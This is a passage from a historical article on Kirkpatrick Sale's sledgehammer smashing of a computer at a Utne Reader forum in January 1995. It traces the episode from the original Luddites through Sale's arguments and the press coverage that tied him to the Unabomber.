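# Kirkpatrick Sale's smashing of a computer at Town Hall, New York, in January 1995

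## From the Luddites to the Town Hall stage, 1811 to January 1995

In January 1995 the American writer Kirkpatrick Sale smashed a personal computer with a sledgehammer on the stage of Town Hall, a concert and lecture hall in midtown Manhattan. He was speaking at a forum of Utne Reader, a magazine that reprinted articles from the alternative press. He called himself a neo-Luddite, after the English textile workers who had attacked machines in the 1810s. Almost everything known about what happened on stage comes from Sale.

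### The Luddites

The Luddites broke machines in organised raids, mainly from 1811 to 1813, and signed threatening letters as Ned Ludd, a leader who probably never existed. What they broke depended on their trade. In Nottinghamshire and the neighbouring counties, where the raids began, framework knitters smashed stocking frames, hand-worked knitting machines of a design more than two hundred years old. In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, targeted shearing frames that did the same work with fewer men. Crowds in Lancashire and Cheshire attacked power looms. The knitters worked on frames themselves and mostly objected to employers using them to make cheap goods at lower wages.

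Lionel Basney's *Questioning Progress*, a 1998 essay on Sale's history of the Luddites and the movement around it, describes local risings with no national organisation or common political programme. Basney writes that most of the men hoped Parliament would help them. Parliament instead made frame-breaking a hanging offence in 1812, and the government sent troops into the textile districts. The journalist Monika Bauerlein, in *The Luddites are Back* (1996), puts the number of troops at 14,000. Basney calls this a larger army than Britain sent to Spain to fight Napoleon, which is true of the 1808 expedition but not of the much bigger force that Wellington later led there.

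By Basney's figures, the Luddites destroyed perhaps £100,000 worth of stocking frames, mills and houses, and the state spent about fifteen times as much to catch and sentence roughly a hundred of the thousands who had risen. The harshest punishment came at York in January 1813, when the authorities hanged seventeen men, three of them for murdering a mill owner. Sale saw a lesson in the Luddites' violence against people. He told Chepesiuk in a July 1996 interview in The Sun that they had the general support of the population while they attacked machinery, but began to lose it when they moved on to people.

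The revolt lasted about fifteen months and left no organisation behind, but the word "Luddite" survived. Basney writes that for some 180 years it stayed on the fringes of common usage as a name for an irrational and violent fear of machines.

### The name revived

Chellis Glendinning, a psychologist in New Mexico, set out to reclaim the word "Luddite". In March 1990 she published "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto". Sale's *The Neo-Luddites* gives the fullest account of how she came to write it. Glendinning had just finished a book, *When Technology Wounds*, about people she called technology survivors, who had fallen ill or been injured after exposure to radiation, pesticides, asbestos, drugs or birth-control devices. Many of them had come to doubt not only the product that harmed them but also the society that had pressed it on them with many promises and little care. This reminded Glendinning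 of the Luddites, who in her view had also opposed a whole system when they attacked its machines.

Her manifesto rests on three principles. The first is opposition to technologies that grow out of a worldview in which rationality is the key to human potential, acquisition the key to fulfilment and technical development the key to social progress. The second is that all technologies are political. She argued that a mass technological society produces tools that help to perpetuate it and its goals of efficiency, production and profit, so those tools are not neutral instruments that serve good or evil equally well. The third is that a critique of any technology must consider its social setting, economic consequences and effects on other living things, as well as its usefulness to people.

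From these principles she proposed dismantling six kinds of technology: nuclear, chemical, biogenetic, electromagnetic, television and computer. In their place she wanted small, decentralised technologies devised by the people who would use them and live with the effects. According to Basney, the manifesto appeared in Utne Reader. If so, the magazine had printed a call to dismantle computer technology five years before it gave Sale a stage in 1995.

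Neo-Luddism, the loose current of thought that took its name from the manifesto, opposes or distrusts much modern technology, but few of its adherents practised machine-breaking, the deliberate destruction of machines as protest or pressure on their owners. In his survey of them, Sale conceded that they tended to oppose the corporations that made machines rather than break the machines. He included self-help groups of asbestos and pesticide victims, campaigners against nuclear power and French farmers who blocked roads over a trade treaty, many of whom would surely have been surprised to be counted. The cases closest to the original Luddites came from the peace movement. In 1987 a woman attacked a missile-system computer at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California with a crowbar, bolt cutters and a hammer, and Sale also counted some fifty "Plowshare" actions since 1980, in which pacifists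 took hammers and paint to weapons at military bases. Smashing a computer as a political statement was therefore not new in 1995, and Sale knew of at least one earlier case.

France had seen a more sustained campaign. Between 1980 and 1983 a Toulouse group called CLODO attacked the offices of computer firms and public computer centres. Its name was a French acronym for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers, and *clodo* is also slang for a tramp. In April 1980 the group attacked Philips Data Systems and bombed an office of the manufacturer CII Honeywell Bull, and the next month it set fire to the premises of International Computers Limited. After a two-year pause, it set off three explosive charges at the computer centre of the Haute-Garonne prefecture in January 1983, causing 30 million francs of damage. That October it burned offices of the American manufacturer Sperry in protest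 at the invasion of Grenada. Members said that they worked in data processing themselves and that the powerful used computers to exploit, keep files on, control and repress people. The police never identified any of them.

CLODO described its attacks as chiefly propaganda, and Sale's act resembled them in that respect. But CLODO also wanted to do damage, and said its attacks caused real losses and delays. It relied on secrecy, attacking at night or in the early morning, and hit equipment that its targets were using. Sale was billed by name and smashed one machine under a spotlight on the organisers' stage. No company lost a day's work as a result.

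### Sale in 1995

Sale was 57 in January 1995 and had written for a living for more than thirty years. He grew up in Ithaca, New York, and edited the student newspaper at Cornell University, where in 1958 he helped lead a protest against rules that kept male and female students apart. He then worked for The New Leader, a left-wing magazine, and for The New York Times Magazine, and spent time in Ghana, the subject of his first book. He made his name with *SDS* (1973), a history of Students for a Democratic Society, the leading organisation of the American student left in the 1960s.

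The later books moved from protest politics to the question of size. *Human Scale* (1980) argued that smaller institutions work better. *Dwellers in the Land* (1985) argued for bioregionalism, the view that people should organise their communities around natural regions rather than state borders. In *The Conquest of Paradise* (1990), Sale attacked the heroic picture of Christopher Columbus and presented him as an imperialist bent on conquest from his first voyage. In 1993 he published a history of the American environmental movement. He had also helped to found the New York Green Party and was a contributing editor of The Nation. His book on the Luddites, *Rebels Against the Future*, brought these interests together by drawing a parallel between the first Industrial Revolution and the computer age.

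Utne Reader's *Kirkpatrick Sale* (1995), a staff profile of a few lines dated 1 January, announced that the book would come out in the spring. It praised him for usually reaching radical subjects "sooner and better than anyone else" and listed neo-Luddism among the terms he had helped to spread.

Utne Reader, a bimonthly from Minneapolis, was changing course at the time. Its circulation had quadrupled between 1987 and 1992, then stalled at a little over 300,000. The Seattle Times' *An `Activist Agenda' For New Utne Reader* (23 December 1994) quotes the founder, Eric Utne, on his plan to give readers "visions" and promote activism. The first issue under the new plan, for January and February 1995, had the cover story "100 Visionaries Who Could Change Your Life". The profile of Sale has the right date and length for an entry in that list, and a forum in New York in January would have made a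 natural launch for it. Neither article mentions the forum, though, so the connection is a guess. The magazine hosted the event where Sale smashed the computer, but it had no general objection to computers. It planned to launch Utne Online, with discussion forums on the internet, later in 1995.

### The evening

Sale described the act to Kevin Kelly, an editor of the technology magazine Wired, in a March 1995 interview. His description, which Elon University reproduces in a database of early predictions about the internet, is the source for the sequence of events on stage.

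Sale told Kelly that he stood behind a lectern, with a computer in front of it, before an audience of 1,500. He had four minutes, and he spoke for about a minute and a half about what was wrong with the technosphere, his word for the whole system of industrial technology, and how it was destroying the biosphere, the living world. Then he went to get "this very powerful sledgehammer". He smashed the screen with one blow and the keyboard with another. He recalled the sound, the insides of the machine spilling into the spotlight and dust hanging in the air. Some of the audience applauded, and he bowed and went back to his chair.

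The account is consistent. A ninety-second talk in a four-minute slot left ample time for two blows and a bow. Almost all desktop screens of the period were glass vacuum tubes coated inside with powder, and a heavy blow to one would produce a loud bang and some dust. Sale assumed that the contents were poisonous, calling them "undoubtedly" so. The short slot and the chair suggest that he was one of several speakers. The computer in front of the lectern and the sledgehammer within reach suggest that the organisers knew what he planned, although Sale did not say who had supplied either object. The computer was probably not his own, since he told Chepesiuk in 1996 that he wrote on a typewriter.

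Sale did not mention hitting the case that held the processor and disks. If the machine was a desktop with separate parts, he destroyed the screen and keyboard but may have left the computer itself intact. The following year, Chepesiuk described the act in slightly stronger terms, telling Sale that he had "publicly smashed a computer to bits". Sale did not dispute this, and answered only that he had wanted to make a dramatic point in a few seconds. He thus confirmed the act a second time but added no detail about the evening.

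It is safer to treat Sale's audience figure of 1,500 as an upper limit. Town Hall seats about that many people, so the figure is possible, but it implies a full house. A speaker looking into a spotlight cannot count an audience, and Sale may simply have repeated the hall's capacity.

In a 2021 article, the technology journalist Steven Levy called the machine an IBM PC and said the sledgehammer weighed ten pounds. Neither detail appears in what Sale told Kelly or Chepesiuk. Both are plausible, but "IBM PC" was for years a loose name for any computer of that type, and the hammer's weight may be inaccurate because Levy reported it twenty-six years after the event.

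Bauerlein's article, published in Utne Reader in March 1996, is the best source for the month and the host. She placed the smashing at a forum that the magazine held in January 1995, and remarked that no police came. She treated the act as a performance and did not say whether she was there. The magazine's staff can be expected to have known the month of their own event, so the date is reasonably secure. Her article does not name Town Hall, however. Sale named it in the passage that Elon University reproduces, but left out the month and the magazine. The usual description of the event combines the two accounts. This is sound if both refer to the same event, and Sale spoke to Kelly of a single occasion, which he contrasted with "other forums" where he tried to discuss technology at more length.

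The exact day of the smashing is unknown. Elon University's catalogue dates the passage January 1, 1995, but the cataloguers seem to have entered January 1 wherever they had only a year, and sometimes they had the wrong year. They gave the same date to another excerpt from the interview, which took place in March, and they dated an article that Sale published in The Nation in 1995 to January 1, 1994. New Year's Day in 1995 was also a Sunday and a public holiday, an odd day for a magazine to hold a forum.

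Web searches turn up no programme for the evening, list of the other speakers, photograph, recording, or witness account independent of Sale's. This may be because few local notices and hardly any amateur pictures from 1995 ever reached the web. Sale gave Cornell sixteen boxes of manuscripts and correspondence connected with his books, which could include a letter of invitation or a printed programme. The most promising second witness is the magazine's founder, Utne, who wrote a memoir, *Far Out Man*. Sale endorsed it, saying that no better guide to the past half-century could be found.

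## What Sale said the act meant

When Kelly asked Sale in March 1995 how he had felt after smashing the computer, Sale said that it was "astonishing how good it made me feel" and that he could not explain it. He told Kelly he had done it because he had only four minutes on stage and thought the blow was a better statement than anything he could say. The passage at Elon University is Sale's longest known explanation of the act.

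Sale meant the act to make the same point as his short talk, that the technosphere was destroying the biosphere. He used a hammer because he had too little time for a longer argument. The pleasure he took in breaking the computer had no obvious place in his case against computers. He came closest to explaining it when he told Chepesiuk that the Luddites must have had fun, drinking in a pub before a raid and returning afterwards to sing and swap stories. He added that it was harder to be a neo-Luddite, because the original Luddite "could see and touch the machine". Breaking a computer may have felt so good because it was an easy target in front of the lectern, while the technosphere is too large and scattered for anyone to hit.

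Chepesiuk also asked whether sabotage was an acceptable tactic, and Sale said no. He thought the Luddites had meant their raids as a statement to politicians and industrialists, and had expected them to change course. He knew nobody in his own day who thought smashing machines would slow the spread of computers. He used the word "statement" for both the Luddites' raids and his own act, but he made his to an audience at a magazine's forum and expected nothing from industry. Sale would probably have agreed with Bauerlein that smashing the computer was a performance.

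Sale was willing to repeat the act on stage. Glendinning (2012), in *interview with a luddite*, recalls an unscripted, unrehearsed play that she and Sale put on with the writer Stephanie Mills at a conference in New York, apparently later in 1995. Glendinning played a modern writer whose publishers insist that she use a computer, and Mills played her psychiatrist. Sale played a Lancashire Luddite of 1811 and arrived in a black cape and high-laced boots. The costume astonished Glendinning, who had known him as an earnest and somewhat introverted intellectual. In the plot they had agreed on, the Luddite enters the writer's dream, asks whether his uprising made her life any easier, then sees the psychiatrist's computer and takes a hammer to it.

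### The case against computers

In the Kelly interview, an article for The Nation and *Rebels Against the Future*, Sale explained the reasoning behind his ninety-second talk. He told Kelly that there were two moral judgments against computers, apart from the environmental and medical harm of making and using them. The first was that computers allowed "the large forces of our civilization" to make money and goods more swiftly and efficiently. The second was that, in the process, those forces destroyed nature faster than ever before. Sale granted, in the excerpt at Elon University, that individuals might find life easier and quicker with a computer, but he called ease and speed industrial virtues, which might not be virtues in another morality.

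In a footnote to his chapter on the neo-Luddites, Sale grouped the charges differently. He treated social and environmental damage as one fatal flaw, arguing that corporations and bureaucracies were using computers to steer the world towards inequality and ecological collapse. The other flaw, he argued, was that computers come between people and nature more completely than any other technology, because they can produce substitutes for nature through biotechnology or in virtual form.

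The book also helps to explain why he attacked a computer rather than a television or a chainsaw. Reece, an environmental activist who reviewed it for The Trumpeter, quotes a passage in which Sale calls the computer an "immense power-multiplier". Sale writes that industrialism had used it to create a technosphere "fundamentally at odds with the biosphere". He had four minutes to attack the whole system, and given this view, a computer was the natural target.

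Kelly replied that Sale was describing the technology of the 1950s. According to Elon University's record of the exchange, Kelly argued that centralised, uniform and passive machines were becoming outmoded, and that engineers were borrowing principles from biology to produce technology that was decentralised, varied and interactive. He said that nature was both dependable and surprising, and that technology could be too. Sale answered that industry designed its technology to make production, consumption and distribution uniform, and that finding a few "nuggets of the contrary" within it did not change the system. When Kelly predicted a wiser and more organic technology, Sale said that this meant using up the world's resources faster. He added that he was not asking Kelly to worship nature, only to have some regard for it.

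Kelly's point is a good reply to the charge that computers impose uniformity, but a much weaker one to the charge that they speed up the use of forests, fish and fuel, since a thousand small firms with good software can strip resources as fast as one large firm. Sale's answer also has a weakness, because if he could dismiss every decentralised or useful machine as an exception, no evidence about particular machines could count against him.

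### Lessons from the Luddites

Sale argued that technologies are never neutral. This is the first of seven lessons he drew from the Luddites in an article in The Nation, which the blog post *A note about Luddism* (2004) dates to 5 June 1995. Both of his moral judgments concern what powerful institutions do with computers, and the lesson answers a critic who could object that better institutions would use them better. In the book he borrowed an argument from Jerry Mander, who had written a well-known attack on television. Mander held that every technology has built-in properties that shape its effects, whoever uses it. A nuclear power plant run by saints would still be dangerous, expensive and centralising.

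Several readers of The Sun rejected this when the magazine printed Chepesiuk's interview. One compared blaming technology for social ills to blaming the bottle for alcoholism. Another, named Colton, wrote that a person can use a hammer to build a shelter or to kill. The magazine printed a reply that is evidently Sale's, since it reuses the example of the saints and the nuclear plant. He insisted that no technology is free of the values of the social and economic forces that create it. But he discussed only "high technologies", which in his view necessarily served speed, control and the exploitation of nature, and did not address the hammer example. The nuclear example is persuasive partly because a reactor does only a few things, whereas a computer can guide a missile or keep a plant nursery's accounts. Sale needed to show that the computer's built-in properties matter more than the differences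 between those uses, but he mostly just asserted it.

The remaining lessons, which Elon University gives in Sale's words, concern the society around the machines and what people can do about it. Sale wrote that industrialism always brings upheaval because it values growth, speed, novelty and power. He took from the critic Herbert Read the maxim that only people who have served an apprenticeship to nature can be trusted with machines. He held that the nation-state will always defend industrialism, making revolt futile and reform ineffectual, but that resistance on moral grounds is still possible and necessary. In his view, this resistance must force a public debate about whether industrial society is viable, and it needs a philosophical analysis that many people share, perhaps even an ideology.

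If revolt is futile and reform does not work, resisters can do little except change minds, and Sale seems to have accepted this. "Until we change our minds," he asked Kelly in an exchange at Elon University, "how are we going to change our technologies?" According to Basney, Kelly opened the interview by asking what the Luddites had achieved besides arson and vandalism. Sale answered that they had raised the question of industrial culture, its meanings and its harms. The Town Hall smashing suits the modest aim of changing minds. But Sale also wanted people to ask what purpose a machine serves, what problem it solves, whether it concentrates or disperses power and whether society can afford it. The smashing suits this aim less well, because it showed the audience what he thought of computers without showing them how to judge other machines.

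Joel Mokyr, an economic historian, doubted that Sale had learned any of this from the Luddites. In *Man Vs. Machine*, his review of the book for Reason, he distinguished the victims of technological change from its ideological opponents. The knitters and croppers were victims, because new machinery made them worse off even as it gave the average Briton cheaper and better cloth. Mokyr considered Sale, who did not appear to have suffered from modern technology, an ideologue who had attributed his own beliefs to the rioters. He found no explicit ideology in Sale's account of the riots, and thought it anachronistic to credit the Luddites with concern for the environment.

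Sale had a partial answer to Mokyr's criticism. He wrote that the workers' grievance "never was just the machinery" but what it stood for, their subjection to forces that were taking away their livelihoods. This is a reasonable reading, since the men had petitioned Parliament before they broke frames, but it does not make them environmentalists. Sale also conceded that the central thinkers of neo-Luddism were philosophical Luddites, and that few of them faced any immediate threat to their own jobs. Mokyr's criticism weakens Sale's history more than it weakens his case against computers, which could be right even if no Luddite would have recognised it.

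### The internet, community and work

In the Sun interview, Sale gave details that he had left out on stage. He told Chepesiuk that people who spent hours alone in front of a screen were cutting themselves off from the real world, and he borrowed the phrase "interactive autism" to describe this. He said that online communication was remote and faceless, and that it drew people away from the meeting hall, the church and the pub, where neighbours with different beliefs had to work out their differences. He also didn't think that the computer met any real need for information, saying that the world already had close to a hundred thousand scientific journals by 1970.

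Collie, the reader who objected most directly, belonged to an online support group for people with a rare kind of spiritual experience and called it a real community. Collie pointed out that the internet was the only route to any relationship for many people who were seriously ill, housebound or socially isolated, and that it freed them from being judged by skin colour, age or appearance. Sale called such communities trivial compared with the damage high technology did. He thought it made more sense to address the causes of discrimination than to cover them with a technological "band-aid". Collie had the stronger argument. The church and the pub had never welcomed everyone, and the promise of a better society does little for a lonely person who cannot leave the house.

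Another letter should have troubled Sale more, because its writer shared his concern for nature. The writer, aged 61, sold ornamental plants by mail order. The printed catalogue used ten large softwood trees a year, while the website gave customers the same information without paper. The reader asked which side of the fence Sale would put such a business on. Sale did not address the case, and wrote only that he could not think of one really serious problem that high technology would alleviate. His own method of weighing the harms of each technology required a comparison, and he could have set the pollution from making computers against the ten trees.

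Sale had more evidence on jobs. In The Nation, as Elon University quotes it, he counted among the likely neo-Luddites several million people whose employers had automated their work or sent it overseas. The book gives the example of the American docks, where the longshoremen's union accepted guaranteed annual wages for life and let the shipping companies bring in containers, which cut the workforce by 90 per cent. Yet Sale found no concerted machine-breaking in modern workplaces, not even among the six million people who lost their jobs between 1988 and 1993. He blamed weak unions that had bargained for compensation instead of fighting the machines. Mokyr drew the opposite conclusion, remarking that the workforce seemed oddly complacent if computers were doing as much harm as Sale believed. The lack of machine-breaking is consistent with either view. Sale's summary of his Town Hall talk mentions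 the living world but not jobs, the grievance for which the Luddites are best known.

### Refusing some machines or all of them

Sale urged people to take a clear-headed look at each technology, reject the harmful ones without guilt and be able to explain why. His model was the Amish, who accept tools that improve their lives and refuse those that harm family and community. He told Kelly that the Luddites had been equally selective. They all worked with machinery, he said, objected only to machinery "hurtful to commonality" and belonged to a trade that had adopted the spinning jenny fairly readily. He suggested to Chepesiuk that a town might turn down a CAT scanner and spend the money on a preventive medicine clinic.

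He made the same case to the journalist David Kupfer (1996) in the summer of 1996, in *An Interview with Kirkpatrick Sale*, which did not mention the smashing. He said each community and bioregion should choose its technologies democratically after weighing the economic, social and environmental costs. MIT Technology Review's *Look Out for the Luddite Label* (1997) listed Sale among the neo-Luddites and defended them on these grounds, saying they "do not oppose technology per se" but ask what good technologies would look like.

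Kelly thought refusal would make little difference. He told Sale that people would choose technology and civilisation, and that the Luddites "will be left behind". His forecast has held up well for computers, but whether people chose freely is harder to settle. Gorman (1995), reviewing the book for the Industrial Worker, wrote that the Luddites and their successors had rebelled against a future they never voted for. Sale could keep his typewriter, but he admitted that he reached a computer whenever he picked up the telephone and that he needed computers to get his books printed. Once the alternatives to a technology have gone, people's use of it is weak evidence that they wanted it.

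In the same interviews Sale condemned more than particular machines. He told Kupfer that Western civilisation was polluted and "needs to be dispensed with", and agreed that his books pointed towards a tribal way of life, by which he meant a small, communal life close to nature. When Chepesiuk asked whether the world would be better off without the typewriter and the bicycle, he answered "Perhaps". He called advances in medicine an ecological disaster because they kept more people alive for longer and so used up more of the world's habitat. In The Nation, according to Elon University, he set an "organic ethos" against the values and technologies of Western civilisation as a whole.

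Barker's web review lists an eighth lesson from the end of *Rebels Against the Future*, in which Sale wrote that if resistance does not bring down industrial civilisation, that civilisation's own excesses will within a few decades, and other kinds of society may then have room to grow. In an excerpt at Elon University, he told Kelly that his optimism was based on the certainty of collapse, and he bet $1,000 on it. His essay *Five Facets of a Myth* credits progress with prosperity for about a sixth of humanity and longer lives for perhaps a third, but still judges the harm too great.

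Sale's position fell between "refuse all of it" and "refuse what is harmful." He did not count his typewriter as high technology, since it had no computer in it. But he named no use of computers that he would accept without regret, and his belief that technologies have built-in properties made it unlikely that he would accept one. The computer he smashed at Town Hall is best understood as a stand-in for all computers and for the industrial system that ran on them.

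The Luddites' choice of targets could show that they objected to particular employers and practices. The historian Theodore Roszak, in *In Defense of the Living Earth*, writes that they threatened owners who refused to bargain and never harmed the property of those who negotiated. Neighbours could work out the terms by seeing which frames survived. Sale had one computer and nobody to bargain with, so his audience could not tell from the blow alone whether he would have spared any machine.

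## How the press reported it, 1995 and 1996

Web searches turn up no news report of the Town Hall smashing from January or February 1995, though a New York paper may have printed a paragraph that survives only in an archive search engines can't reach. A lack of interest in computers would not explain the lack of reports, since Newsweek published an issue on "technomania". According to Elon University, Sale quoted a passage from that issue to Kelly in March, which described the new technology as "outstripping our capacity to cope".

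### Wired, June 1995

The story seems to have spread through Kelly's interview with Sale in the June 1995 issue of Wired. Kelly asked Sale how he had felt after smashing the computer, so Kelly had heard about it by March, perhaps from Sale or his publisher. The headline, preserved in Elon University's catalogue, described Sale as a leader of the neo-Luddites and Kelly as an authority on "neo-biological technology", and included the question "Food Fight, Anyone?" The interview presented the smashing as an anecdote in a quarrel between two authors, and readers had only Sale's account of it.

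The same issue had an essay by the media critic Jon Katz, "Return of the Luddites". Katz called Sale's book on the rise of the Sunbelt prescient and his portrait of Columbus brilliant, but was much harder on *Rebels Against the Future*. In the passages at Elon University, which do not mention the sledgehammer, he described Sale as a "card-carrying member" of the Eastern media elite who disliked popular culture and almost everything else from the past century or two. He accused Sale of treating phobias about digital culture as revealed truth and of giving statistics without source or context.

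Katz granted that technology could be destructive, and he predicted that Luddite beliefs, or 21st-century versions of them, would soon be widely known. But he called the idea that anyone could dismantle the new machinery "the silliest kind of sophistry". This objection is stronger against Glendinning's manifesto than against Sale, who expected industrial civilisation to collapse by itself.

Katz also objected to the people who had taken up the Luddites' name. The essay's subtitle attributed the movement to "second-wave intellectuals". He elaborated five years later in Slashdot's *The Return Of The Luddites*, contrasting the original Luddites, whom he called "genuine heroes", with "wannabe anti-technology intellectuals". Mokyr made a similar point more carefully in his review of Sale's book. Katz's own account of the Luddites was unreliable. In another passage at Elon University, he calls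 them a "radical agrarian movement" of people who had worked on their own farms, but the Nottinghamshire knitters were textile workers, and many of them rented their frames.

### The answering machine

Between Kelly's interview and its publication, the Unabomber made his political aims public. He was called that because his early targets were universities and airlines. Over 17 years, he posted or planted bombs that killed three people and injured 23 (Poynter, 2015). In April 1995 he wrote to one of his victims and to The New York Times. *Picture of Unabomber Begins to Emerge* (Los Angeles Times, 1995) quoted his aim, the "destruction of the worldwide industrial system", and suggested that he yearned for an "ecotopia" without computers.

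Sale had smashed the computer three months before those letters and had told Kelly how good it felt about a month before them, so neither the act nor the interview was a comment on the bomber's aims. But by June, Wired's readers had probably heard of a man who wanted an end to computers and sent bombs to people who worked on them, which made Sale's delight in smashing one harder to take as harmless theatre.

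*Die, Computer, Die!*, a feature by the journalist Bob Ickes that New York magazine ran on 24 July 1995, explicitly linked the bomber to Sale. It opened with a letter the bomber had sent to a Yale computer scientist he had maimed, in which he claimed that many people bitterly resented the way "techno-nerds" were changing the world. Ickes thought the letter captured what many affluent and apparently sane Americans felt about computers. He wrote that the bomber had merely appropriated a 200-year-old ideology, Luddism. Kelly told Ickes that if he "didn't know better", he would say the bomber sounded "a lot like Kirkpatrick Sale".

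Kelly was joking, and he was comparing the two men's opinions, not their actions. He presumably had little to go on beyond the letters and news reports, since the newspapers that had the bomber's manifesto did not print long extracts until August. Ickes described the neo-Luddite movement as fundamentally nonviolent, but his readers first came across Sale's name in a sentence about a murderer.

In the next scene, at home in Greenwich Village, Sale refused to explain why he owned a telephone answering machine. Ickes could not reconcile his owning one with his view that the personal computer was a moral catastrophe and the Brooklyn Bridge a needless technology. "My answering that won't really get us anywhere," Sale told him. Sale asked what difference it made and said his book was about computerised systems that people had never agreed to, which destroyed their experience of nature and took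 their jobs. The scene does not mention Town Hall.

Other neo-Luddites faced the same charge of inconsistency. Glendinning recalls that every interview ended with the question "Do you own a computer?" She enjoyed saying no until 2002, when an acquaintance brought her a cast-off laptop. She had bought an answering machine in 1978 and spent most of an evening perfecting her message. In her memoir she calls the interviewers' question curious, arguing that the history that matters is that of the technological system people live in, not of the things they own.

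Sale's reply to Ickes was weaker than it needed to be, since nobody had forced an answering machine on him. But owning one did not make his claims about nature and jobs false. He could have followed his own advice to judge each technology separately and said that he found the answering machine acceptable. Perhaps he avoided this because Ickes would then have asked why a computer was not acceptable too.

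### Sale's reply to the Unabomber comparison

In June 1995 the bomber sent a 35,000-word manifesto to The New York Times and The Washington Post, offering to stop killing if either paper printed it in full within three months. The FBI gave copies to dozens of professors, hoping one would recognise the work of a former student or colleague, as The Spokesman-Review reported in *FBI Turns To Academia For Unabomber Leads* (1995). The FBI also asked Sale to review the manuscript, according to The Nation's *April 3, 1996* (2015). Sale made his living by writing rather than teaching, so the agents probably came to him because, like Kelly, they had noticed how close his ideas were to the bomber's.

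The Post printed the manifesto on 19 September, just as Sale's article about it reached newsstands in The Nation's issue of 25 September. Sale called the manifesto "woodenly written, full of academic jargon and pop psychology, repetitive and ill-argued". But he also wrote that "the Unabomber and I share a great many views", a line that Bauerlein picked out. He wanted the manifesto's opening sentence, which calls the Industrial Revolution a disaster for the human race, at the forefront of American politics.

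In the part of the article that The Nation reprinted in 2015, Sale agreed with the bomber that reform was not enough to change a society's direction, and said he might even agree that revolution was necessary in certain circumstances. He had called revolt futile in the same magazine in June 1995. He could not work out what kind of revolution the bomber wanted. Parts of the manifesto describe a massive change in attitudes to technology, followed by a gradual and fairly painless end to the industrial system. Elsewhere the bomber wants to promote social instability and smash what is left of the system, and seems to take the French and Russian revolutions as models. Sale found the peaceful version "somewhat peculiar" in a man who had been killing people. It was also close to Sale's own programme of changing minds and waiting for the collapse.

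Kelly had joked that the two men sounded alike, and Sale's candid reply could not end the comparison, because he agreed that to a large extent they did. They differed most in what they had done, since Sale had broken one machine on a stage and hurt nobody.

*Heed the Message, Not the Messenger* (1995), an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times of 20 September, also separated the bomber's ideas from his methods. The writer found the manifesto's language wooden and its logic murky, but shared the bomber's fear that industrial society was heading for economic collapse and environmental disaster. The writer argued that people who feel a vast and manipulative system has taken control of their lives may come to see violence as the only way to hurt it. The piece does not mention the smashing. It is so like Sale's article that he may have written it, so it is poor evidence that anyone else agreed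 with him.

### The bomber's share of the attention

Glendinning attributes much of that year's interest in neo-Luddism to the bomber. She writes that requests for interviews came "at a gallop" when he was in the news, and that Sale's history of the Luddite rebellion got more attention than it would have without him. She was writing 17 years later, but as Sale's friend and ally she had little reason to exaggerate a murderer's part in Sale's success.

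Her account of the year does not mention the Town Hall smashing, but it describes a play in which Sale was to smash another computer with a hammer. The play was the Friday-night highlight of a conference, "Technology and Its Discontents", which the organisers advertised in newspapers, on the radio and with flyers around Greenwich Village. A few weeks later, she recalls, The Village Voice ran a cartoon mocking the group as foolhardy, and Ickes's article appeared, condescendingly calling her adobe house a "mud hut". If she remembers the order correctly, Sale acted out a second computer-smashing in New York by early summer, within about six months of the first.

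Kelly interviewed Sale before the bomber's April letters, so the earliest interest in Sale must have had another cause. Kirkus Reviews (1995) reviewed the book in an April issue. The reviewer thought Sale's anger clear enough but his remedies "unpersuasive", and called him "a little coy" about what he would do, perhaps without knowing that he had taken a sledgehammer to a computer.

Other reviewers, including Gorman and Reece, mentioned neither the smashing at Town Hall nor the Unabomber. Gorman, writing in December 1995, had good reason to bring up both, because his main complaint was that Sale became uncertain when he advised readers what to do. He thought Sale put too little faith in mass action, although several of the successes in the book, including some in France and India, had depended on it. To Gorman, Sale seemed to prefer a philosophical resistance rooted in old spiritual traditions,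 which was of little help to people who had none. Reece was most impressed by Sale's treatment of the destruction of nature.

The book and Wired's interest in it are enough to explain the attention Sale received in the spring of 1995. From the summer on, much of the attention came from interest in the Unabomber. The sledgehammer was mainly a topic for interviewers. Kelly raised it in 1995 and Chepesiuk in July 1996, but Kupfer, who also interviewed Sale that summer, did not. The Unabomber came up far more widely, and not only in connection with Sale. In Fifth Estate's *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society*, a writer recalls co-workers joking that a colleague with openly Luddite views must be the Unabomber. The FBI's hotline received at least 20,000 tips before agents arrested Ted Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, in April 1996.

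### Utne Reader's verdict

Bauerlein's article appeared in March 1996, a month before the bomber's arrest, in the magazine that had hosted the Town Hall event. She compared the smashing to the bombings, writing that Sale's act, "as he and everyone else knew, was strictly performance", and that the killings were too, "in a creepier sense". The comparison has some force, because the bomber had offered to stop killing in return for publication and was using his victims to get an audience. But Sale damaged only a computer, in front of people who had chosen to come.

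Bauerlein complained that headline writers had moved on once the excitement over the manifesto faded, and had barely mentioned how many other people had doubts about industrial technology. She wrote that the bomber could have lifted some of his points from Sale's books, but equally from Mander, Glendinning, the farmer and essayist Wendell Berry or many others. Her point answered Kelly's joke better than Sale's own reply did, because so many writers held these views that they did not point to Sale in particular.

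Bauerlein described some of these other doubters, including people who had lost jobs to automation or seen industrial waste poison their backyards. Others belonged to the Lead Pencil Club, founded by a New York publisher. The television journalist Ted Koppel was a contributor to the club's forthcoming book of essays against the electronic revolution. Scott Savage, the editor of Plain magazine in Ohio, was organising a Second Luddite Congress for 25 April 1996 and hoped to transform industrial society without confrontation. She also mentioned bored and resentful employees, whose sabotage was costing American companies billions.

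She was critical of the neo-Luddites too, and considered most of them "long on talk and short on action". She thought most coverage treated technology as either wonderful or terrible, and her "particularly disturbing example" was Sale's debate with Kelly, which had ended in their bet. Her complaint fits Wired's "food fight" and Ickes's opening, but is less fair to Gorman and Reece, who took the doubts seriously in much smaller publications. It also applies to Utne Reader's own forum, which gave Sale only four minutes.

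## How the story was retold, 1997 to 2026

After the Unabomber's arrest, reporters had less reason to call neo-Luddites. Writers still mentioned the Town Hall smashing as a colourful detail in articles about other subjects, but they often changed the details of what happened.

### One computer or several

In 2000, on the technology site Slashdot, Katz wrote that Sale routinely smashed computers, "figuratively or literally", before college audiences. The phrase allows for a figurative reading, but it still suggests that Sale toured campuses with a sledgehammer. The most widely read short biography of Sale online omits the qualification and states that he used to open personal appearances by smashing a computer. Its source is Kelly's interview, but in the passage that Elon University reproduces, Sale described smashing one computer on one evening, after giving a short talk. Even Kelly, who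 had interviewed Sale, later used the plural. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) introduces Sale as a writer with "some notoriety for smashing computers with a sledge hammer".

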